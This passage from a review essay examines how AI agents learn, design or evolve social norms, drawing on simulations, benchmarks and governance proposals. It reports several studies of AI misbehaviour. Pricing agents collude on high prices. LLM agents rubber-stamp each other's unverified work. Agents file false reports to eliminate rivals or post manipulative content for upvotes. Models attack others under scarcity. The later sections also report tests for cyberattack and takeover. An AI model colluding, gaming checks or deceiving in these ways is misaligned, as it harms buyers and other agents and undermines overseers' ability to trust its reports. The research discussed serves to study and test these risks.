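If the newcomer follows a rule once it is 95% sure of it, it will start bumping elbows after the sixth observation. Seeing a handshake next would multiply the odds by 0.1/0.7 and lower its belief to 85%.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents get these probabilities by working out what someone with certain interests would do with and without the rule. If a hungry person walks past ripe apples in a neighbour's field, this is strong evidence of a rule, because hunger alone would lead the person to take some.

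In their main test, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five of 68 possible rules, such as a rule that cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty. After 300 steps, the newcomer had identified an average of 83% of the rules they followed. Agents that learn norms from sanctions by trial and error, like those of Vinitsky and colleagues, need millions of steps.

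But only 32% of the rules the newcomer believed in were real, which amounts to about four real rules and nine false ones. Some false rules overlapped with real ones. Others came from coincidence, such as a rule that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty. The cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so nobody broke the rule. A newcomer to our town could make the same mistake if the six people it saw bumping elbows all had their hands full of shopping. Watching for sanctions might help, since nobody would frown at a handshake, but these experiments had no sanctions.

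The newcomer also missed a real rule, which required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaners to pay them. The newcomer's belief in this rule averaged only 40% at the end, probably because the newcomer could not tell a rule that people struggle to follow from one that does not exist.

Such errors matter more when newcomers later become the examples that others learn from. In one test, agents had limited lifespans, and newcomers replaced those that died. A ban on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the group eventually forgot its obligations even when agents lived for 600. In another test, three learners that started without any rules came to share some, many of which served no purpose. The agents were designed to prefer following rules, so they could sustain a rule that nobody enforced or benefited from.

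### When agents disagree about what is fair

All these methods assume the newcomer is willing to follow whatever convention it finds. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers agents that all want to cooperate but have learned different principles of fairness. Suppose Ana and Tom each send an agent to choose between two plans, and neither gets anything unless the agents choose the same one.

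| | Ana's payoff | Tom's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the first plan | 4 | 1 |
| Both choose the second plan | 2 | 2 |

Neither plan is better than the other for both people. The first has the larger total payoff, 5 against 4, and the second has the larger minimum payoff, 2 against 1. If both agents followed the same coin toss, Ana would average 3 and Tom 1.5. This gives the largest product of the two payoffs (4.5, against 4 for either plan), the standard that the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining. A reasonable principle therefore supports each outcome, and agents trained on different principles may end up with nothing.

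Stastny and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents could collect some coins only together and others only alone. Collecting every coin together gave the largest total but favoured one player. Reducing the inequality meant letting the other player sometimes take a coin alone. The agents punished partners that seemed to be cheating, but sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating.

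The researchers then tried *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow more than one principle. If such an agent sees its partner following another principle on its list, it picks a principle from the list again at random instead of punishing the partner. In the table, a score of 1 is the best possible result under one of the two principles, and 0 means that cooperation failed.

| | Player 2 wants the largest total | Player 2 wants less inequality | Player 2 accepts either |
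|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 wants the largest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1 wants less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1 accepts either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The disagreement did severe harm in one direction, with a score of 0.12, but almost none when the players swapped principles (0.92). This may be because the game favours one player. In the low-scoring case, making only player 2 adaptive raised the score to 0.69, while making only player 1 adaptive raised it to 0.91.

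But stubborn agents can exploit flexible ones. In the example with two plans, suppose two flexible agents end up with each plan half the time, so that Ana averages 3 and Tom 1.5. Ana gets 4 if her agent insists on the first plan while Tom's stays flexible, and Tom gets 2 if his agent insists on the second while Ana's stays flexible. So each has a reason to send a stubborn agent, but if both do, neither gets anything. Stastny and colleagues argue that this conflict remains even if the agents can communicate. Their solution also requires each agent to know the other's payoffs and a person to write the list of principles in advance.

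### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, thinks that developers should give AI agents a general ability to learn a community's norms. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she and two colleagues call this *normative competence* and divide it into three abilities:

1. Detecting sanctions. The robot holds out a hand, and the other person steps back and goes quiet. The robot has to recognise this as disapproval.
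2. Attributing them to conduct. The person may have disliked the hand, the robot's loud voice or how close it stood.
3. Adjusting later behaviour. The robot tries an elbow next time, or keeps its distance.

Developers now mostly train models on people's preferences or on written principles. In her talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) objected to "stuffing" a model with a list of norms and values. Her example is a model that has learned not to draw only white people and is then asked to draw German soldiers of 1943. A human illustrator would know what was appropriate or ask what the pictures were for.

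The essay argues more generally that nobody can write instructions for every situation. People fill the gaps in a contract by looking to outside norms and laws, but these have gaps too, and they change. An agent therefore has to work out what a community accepts at the moment it acts. Hadfield and her colleagues also want institutions that tell agents which norms are in force, and agents that help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that ignore the law.

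This is convincing for greetings, since no list could include a custom that a town adopted last month. It is less convincing as a replacement for fixed values, because a group can punish almost anything. The essay describes an official who urges a retailer to drop a supplier, in one version because the supplier opposed the official's re-election. If the whole town started punishing firms that dealt with the supplier, an agent that simply avoided punishment would drop it. Hadfield and her colleagues partly answer this by following Adam Smith, who thought a moral person tries to avoid *deserving* blame, even if nobody would blame them. But the agent then needs a way to tell deserved from undeserved blame, which seems to require values that do not depend entirely on local reactions. An agent could use its fixed values to decide which norms to refuse and its normative competence to learn the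 rest.

### How well do current models do this?

Tests from late 2026 suggest that the best language models can often learn an unfamiliar norm but learn too little from watching others. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a newcomer joined five to nine other agents in a simulated place such as a café or a post office. The community followed one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as leaving by a particular door or queueing in a zigzag. Anyone who broke the norm was marked with a red X that everyone could see. After 200 steps, the newcomer was given new tasks, and it succeeded at a task only if it finished without breaking the norm.

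| Newcomer | Success in the same place | Success in a new place |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol could usually follow a norm it knew, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. Because the red X made sanctions easy to detect, the benchmark mostly tests the second and third of Hadfield's abilities. The 88% success rate for people counts only the best person on each of 25 norms, so it shows that the tasks are possible rather than how well most people would do.

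The models' beliefs improved most after they had broken the norm themselves, less after they had seen someone else break it, and hardly at all after they had seen others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol once wrongly inferred that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It then saw 173 moves that broke this rule without receiving a red X, but revised its belief only when it was penalised itself. Most of the human participants reported learning at least as much from watching others as from their own mistakes. People are unlikely to welcome a robot that has to offend them before it learns their customs.

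Wynn and colleagues found that newcomers copied unenforced habits, which is a different weakness. The newcomers that followed the norm best also tended to copy the most habits. Remembering the last ten debates was not enough to learn the norms, even with a leading model, so the newcomers needed extra components to infer them.

Li and colleagues saw less of this copying. They took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. The two results are compatible, because Li and colleagues chose norms that were already easy for the model and they marked each violation clearly. Wynn and colleagues' newcomers got only "No response" and had to guess what they had done wrong, as people often must when others disapprove of them.

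Training has helped only a little so far. Li and colleagues trained a small model to choose acceptable actions and to judge whether other agents' actions broke a norm. Its success on norms it had not seen in training rose from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still hardly changed its beliefs after watching other agents.

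## Should norms among AI agents be designed or left to emerge?

An agent that learns to follow its group's norms will behave only as well as those norms allow, so it matters where the norms come from. Developers and governments can write rules before the agents meet, or let the agents settle on norms themselves. In a middle course, institutions state the rules and many parties enforce them.

### Rules of the road for robots

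In the early 1990s, a Stanford University project planned to fill a new building with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) looked for a way to keep such robots from colliding. One person could program them all, but would have to redo the work whenever a robot joined or left. Or the robots could negotiate each time two of them were about to collide, but in a crowded building they might spend nearly all their time negotiating.

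Their solution was a *social law*, a restriction that every programmer obeys and can count on the others to obey. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on and none has to negotiate.

They proved what two traffic laws would achieve for robots on a square grid. The first makes every robot keep moving along one closed route that passes through every square. The robots never collide, even if they can't sense each other, but they can't choose their own moves. On a grid of 100 by 100 squares, a robot that needs to reach the square right behind it must make 9,999 moves.

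The second law resembles a city's one-way system and requires robots that can see adjacent squares. Neighbouring main streets run in opposite directions, the first robot to reach a junction goes first, and a fixed route leads through each block. Within these limits, the robots plan their own trips. On a large grid with few robots, there are still no collisions, and a trip as long as the grid is wide takes at most about three times as long as it would for a robot alone.

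The best argument for fixing rules in advance is that the designer can prove that they work before any agent moves, which avoids a learning period full of crashes. A law can also secure results that self-interested agents rarely reach. In the staircase game, Ana can guarantee herself at most 2 points, by not sweeping. If a law makes everyone sweep, she is guaranteed 3.

These guarantees hold only if every robot obeys. Under the first traffic law, one robot going the wrong way would crash into others that can't see it coming.

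In 1997, Shoham and Tennenholtz gave three reasons why designers can't settle every rule ahead of time. The designers may not know what the society of agents will be like, the society may change, and working out the rules may take too much computation. Shoham and Tennenholtz had already shown that finding a useful social law is in general NP-complete, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

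Technical standards are today's equivalent of these traffic laws. HTTPS, for example, specifies how browsers and websites encrypt what they send each other. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and Hadfield (2025) argue that agents will need similar shared protocols, for instance to trace an action to a particular agent or user and to detect and remedy harm. The AI Frontiers piece *Gillian Hadfield* mentions an "Agent ID" that would make agents accountable to the legal and financial systems. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites the US standards agency NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative for "interoperable and secure" agents.

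*Institutional AI* (2026) goes further and would also write the sanctions into a machine-readable set of rules. It argues that human institutions can rely on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation, but that institutions for AI agents should use only explicit, verifiable mechanisms. This may be too pessimistic about informal pressure, since the language models in Bito and colleagues' simulated meeting conformed more when their names were on their ballots. But a habit picked up in training is unreliable when an agent can gain a lot by breaking the rule.

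The main objection to designing norms is that rules stay in force after the situation they were written for has changed. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives a current example. Websites' long-standing rules against bots now also stop agents that people send to act for them. The paper proposes that users should ordinarily be entitled to send an agent, that agents should disclose whom they work for and why, and that platforms should have to justify restrictions by pointing to actual or likely harm. Protocols will not settle what counts as likely harm, so somebody still has to decide.

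### What a message format settles

A designer can also fix part of a practice and leave the rest to the agents. Zhang and Woisetschläger (2026), in *SIGN*, tried this in a naming game with 12 or 24 copies of a small language model, Phi-3 Mini, and a list of 12 names. In some groups, the agents answered in free text, and a program tried to find a name in it. In others, each agent had to give its choice in a short fixed template. An agent that didn't follow the template got a reminder and one more try.

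| Group size | Encounters remembered | Agreement with free text | Agreement with the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.11 | not tested |
| 24 | 0 | 0.13 | not tested |
| 12 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 5 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 24 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The abstract reports "up to 5.8× higher agreement", which appears to compare the best result in the table (0.64) with the worst (0.11). Those groups differed in memory as well as format, and agents that remember nothing can't form a convention from past encounters. Among groups with equal memory, the template roughly doubled agreement. This is still a large effect, though each figure averages only three runs and the spread was wide in one case (0.61 ± 0.29).

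The template standardized how an agent stated its choice so that its partner could read it, but left open which of the 12 names the agent chose. Even with the template, the groups stopped well short of full agreement. The experimenters also built in some of the convergence by having an agent adopt its partner's name with a preset probability after a mismatch. Similarly, HTTPS protects a message in transit but does not ensure that the offer it contains is fair.

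### When agents settle on high prices

Agents that form their own conventions can adapt to things a designer never foresaw and use knowledge a central designer doesn't have. Robots that work in the same corridor every day may learn that deliveries block it at noon, which the person writing rules for the whole building wouldn't know. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that software standards often emerge this way, long before any official regulation. If a convention stops working, the agents can also drift to another without waiting for someone to change the rules.

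Pricing algorithms are a good test of this argument because they adapt very well. Two competing sellers are in much the same position as Ana and Tom on the staircase. Suppose each earns 3 a day if both charge a high price and 2 if both charge the competitive price. If only one cuts its price, it takes all the customers and earns 5, while the other earns nothing. On any single day, a seller earns more by cutting its price. But if the cut starts a price war, the seller gains 2 on the first day and then loses 1 on each day of the war. If it values later earnings as much as immediate ones, cutting is a mistake when the war lasts more than two days.

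In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had algorithms that learn by trial and error (Q-learning) repeatedly set prices against each other in a simulated market. Nobody told the algorithms to cooperate and they could not communicate, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the others punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The same thing happened when the researchers varied the number of sellers, gave them different costs or made demand uncertain.

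Anagnou and Salge count the sellers' behaviour as a norm because it meets their three tests: it is regular, punishment maintains it, and 1,000 runs with identical settings ended at different prices. The norm works for the sellers, who solved a prisoner's dilemma in the same way as neighbours who keep a staircase clean by scolding. But the buyers pay for it, and they had no way to punish anyone.

The most serious objection to leaving norms to emerge is that a convention can suit all its members and still be bad for everyone else, because agents adapt to whoever can reward or penalise them. Members don't always do well either. Groups of language models can settle on an option that their members did not favour at first, and a small committed minority can sometimes overturn an established convention.

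Language models have behaved similarly. Knudsen (2026) reports in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* that an Anthropic experiment on how well agents work together led to price-fixing and sabotage. Collusion may be harder to sustain when sellers differ from each other. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), sellers with unequal access to market data need more patience to keep prices high. A seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably tell a secret price cut from a slow week, so its threat of a price war isn't credible.

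Outside penalties can help if they are the right kind. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) cites a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which fixed fines alone have no effect on the price a cartel eventually charges, while damages lower it. Damages grow with the overcharge, so they give colluding sellers a reason to keep it small, while a fixed fine of 100 is the same whether they overcharge by 1 or by 10.

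Some practices persist even after the incentive behind them has gone. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, had pairs of language-model agents check each other's work under a rule they could not satisfy, with a reward that favoured accepting it anyway. The pairs came to approve each other's unverified work. He then changed one thing at a time:

- When he told the agents that the reward had stopped, they still accepted unverified work in some episodes. Adding a penalty made no significant difference.
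- When he replaced one agent and removed the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the old agent sometimes still did.
- When he replaced one agent and kept the reward, the pair slid back into collusion, even if the newcomer was a different model.
- When he wiped the agents' memories, the collusion always ended. Wiping only part of them was often not enough.
- When he repaired the faulty channel that had caused the problem, the agents at once rejected bad work as reliably as new ones.

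Q-learning sellers, by contrast, stop colluding when they get a new rival. The last result on the list is encouraging for designers because it suggests they can sometimes end a bad practice by fixing the situation that produced it, without writing a rule against it.

### One ruling and many enforcers

In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell (2026) want to keep enforcement spread among many parties but give them a common reference. They build on a theory by Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast, in which order depends on ordinary members being willing to punish wrongdoers and punishing the same things. The second condition requires what they call a *classification institution*, a shared source of judgments about which conduct is acceptable. In a small band of foragers, this may be just talk around the fire, while larger societies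 have courts and legislatures.

Suppose a firm gains 5 points by ignoring a court judgment and loses 1 for each of its ten trading partners that stops dealing with it. If only four partners think it did anything wrong and stop, the firm still gains 1 point overall. If seven stop because everyone trusts the court's ruling, the firm loses 2 points overall, even though the court itself hasn't punished anyone.

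For AI agents, Hadfield and colleagues propose *Model Specification Institutions*. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write a document setting out what agents may do, and the institution would turn it into training examples. When the document leaves a case unclear, an agent could send a question to a human jury, or to a program that predicts what such a jury would decide. Democratic procedures, not the companies that build the agents, would determine who takes part. A trade association might set up such an institution for its members, and a state might set one up for questions of law.

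The best argument for this combination is that it addresses weaknesses of both alternatives. A group can change one ruling and keep the rest of its rules, as countries did when they began to require seat belts. People affected by the agents' conduct can also have a say; for example, buyers could sit on the jury that rules on pricing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the proposal among the institutions that could give agents guidance on acceptable behaviour.

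The agents would still need normative competence, the ability to work out what others will punish. They would also need to obey when nobody is looking. An agent that breaks rules only when it won't get caught is very good at avoiding sanctions, so Hadfield and her co-authors suggest also counting how many punishable acts an agent commits beyond what a full member of the community would, whether or not anyone punishes those acts.

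The best-supported objection is that agents can use enforcement to attack others. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups of agents that marketed products on social media, ran competing chatbots or fished in the same lake. Half the agents in each group were bad, including some models that had learned from bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the three settings. All agents knew the rules and could report violations. In the simplest version, any report permanently removed the reported agent.

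The bad agents broke more rules, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they filed many false reports. Nobody had trained them to do this, but some wrote in their reasoning that it would get rid of competitors. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing group, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing by others harms them too. Enforcement worked better there because the bad agents happened to benefit from reporting honestly.

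Ye and Steinhardt then tried sturdier systems that estimate each agent's reliability over time and penalise repeated false reports more and more heavily. The best one removed half as many good agents as the simple system while working equally well against bad ones, which answers part of the objection. But someone must decide which reports are false before they can be penalised, so a system of many enforcers still seems to need something like Hadfield's institutions.

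### Living together without shared values

Hadfield's institutions produce one ruling for a community, and communities disagree. In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) consider such disagreement normal and lasting. They believe much work on AI alignment assumes that rational people with enough time and information would converge on a single ethics. They drop that assumption and ask how people who never agree can live together.

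On one account, people who disagree about values get along through conventions, norms and institutions. Members of opposing parties can pass laws together if they follow the legislature's procedures, whatever they think of each other's values. Drivers with incompatible religions still avoid hitting each other. Not everyone has to like the arrangement. Someone who loses in court may accept the ruling because the process was fair, and others may go along out of self-interest, fear or habit.

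For AI, this leads them to four principles. First, agents should know the context they are working in, because a joke that is fine from a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place from technical support, even if the same model runs both. Second, communities should be able to adjust the norms of the agents they use, within wider limits set by society. Third, the agents should keep learning from feedback. Fourth, authority over them should be spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators.

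This is persuasive for conventions like greetings, where two people need to match but don't need to explain their reasons. It is less persuasive when the arrangement itself causes the harm. Calvano's sellers also coexisted peacefully without shared values. If fear and habit can hold a society together, its stability is poor evidence that it treats everyone decently.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that mere social pressure can be mistaken for a norm, and calls for a basic test of whether a norm is fit for its purpose. *Position* (2026) argues that AI systems should aim at goals such as honesty and competence instead of whatever values people currently hold. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) objects to solutions that rely on process alone, because even a fair procedure can produce an instruction that a machine misreads.

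Leibo and colleagues reply that they do not mean "anything goes". Societies that protect diversity also depend on widely held procedural norms and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes, and people can defend these as practical necessities without calling them timeless truths. This reply seems fair, but it reintroduces a small set of rules that somebody has to choose and no community may adjust.

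They also consider the possibility that powerful AI systems will manipulate the feedback they are supposed to learn from. They propose decentralised feedback that gets stronger under attack, but do not explain how to build it. In the experiments with false reports, the reports came from many separate agents and the system still removed the wrong ones, which shows that decentralisation alone isn't enough.

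### What agents do and what they say

There is little evidence from agents outside experiments, and much of it consists of what agents write. *MoltNet* found recurring patterns of posts within communities on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. These patterns count as conduct, because posting is what agents do there. The complaints about automated messages and the warnings under risky instructions only show what agents say. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* does not show whether any agent followed those instructions or held back because of the warnings. It suggests using records of the agents' actions and tool use to find out how such feedback affects behaviour.

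Agents on Moltbook post warnings under risky posts, but their approval can also encourage bad conduct. Ye and Steinhardt cite a 2026 study by Riegler and Gautam in which agents seeking influence posted manipulative content to win upvotes from their peers, which act as a mild reward.

Anagnou and Salge describe a simulation by Vallinder and Hughes (2025) in which groups of twelve agents decided how much to give each other. Each agent wrote its own strategy in a sentence. The better-scoring half survived each generation, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, giving rose in groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell in groups of GPT-4o, while groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash often stopped cooperating. When agents could spend their own resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, but Gemini agents punished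 too much and scored lower as a result. These are old models, and results also varied between runs of the same model, so the ranking matters less than the finding that the groups developed in different directions.

In another 2025 simulation, by Masumori and Ikegami, the only stated consequence was that an agent would die if its energy ran out. When a task required crossing a deadly zone, GPT-4o and several other models complied only 33% of the time. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked others at rates above 80%. It is hard to see a norm in this behavior, and the agents may have been acting out survival stories from their training data.

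Researchers can test whether a sanction changes an agent's conduct by making it harsher. If only the agent's apologies change, Anagnou and Salge conclude that the sanction affects nothing the agent has a stake in.

### Testing groups instead of single agents

A pricing algorithm could pass a test on its own and still collude once it is in use. If its rival in the test never changes price, the algorithm can't start a price war or learn that it will be rewarded for not undercutting. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists collusion, errors that spread from agent to agent, and leaks of information between agents among the risks that tests of single agents can't predict. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) adds that agents that would never spread false information on their own may do so as a group, when each one passes on what it heard from the others.

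*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends putting the full group of agents, set up as it will be used, in a closed environment and letting them interact for many rounds. Testers can then measure things that don't exist for a single agent. In a market, the most important is probably what buyers pay, since the sellers' own scores would look excellent. Running the same group many times would show whether it always reaches the same outcome. Testers can also use Cahyono's method of replacing a member, wiping its memory or withdrawing a reward to find out what keeps a practice going. If the group has a reporting system, they can count how many honest agents it removes.

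The size of the test group matters too. Some of Flint and colleagues' simulated groups became predictable only at about 10,000 agents. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which agents that help each other can start to multiply without limit once there are enough of them, so a test with a small group would show nothing wrong. There is no data yet on whether real systems have such a threshold. The paper suggests that laboratories measure how results change as they add agents, which would be useful even if there is no threshold.

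*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports some early tests of this kind on a model trained to maximise a group's joint reward. No agent joined a cyberattack or took control from humans, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. These are good results, but an agent can recognise a cyberattack or a doctored report as wrong on first seeing it. The high prices among Calvano's sellers developed over many rounds of ordinary price-setting, without any such obviously wrong choice. A test for that kind of harm has to run long enough for a practice to form.
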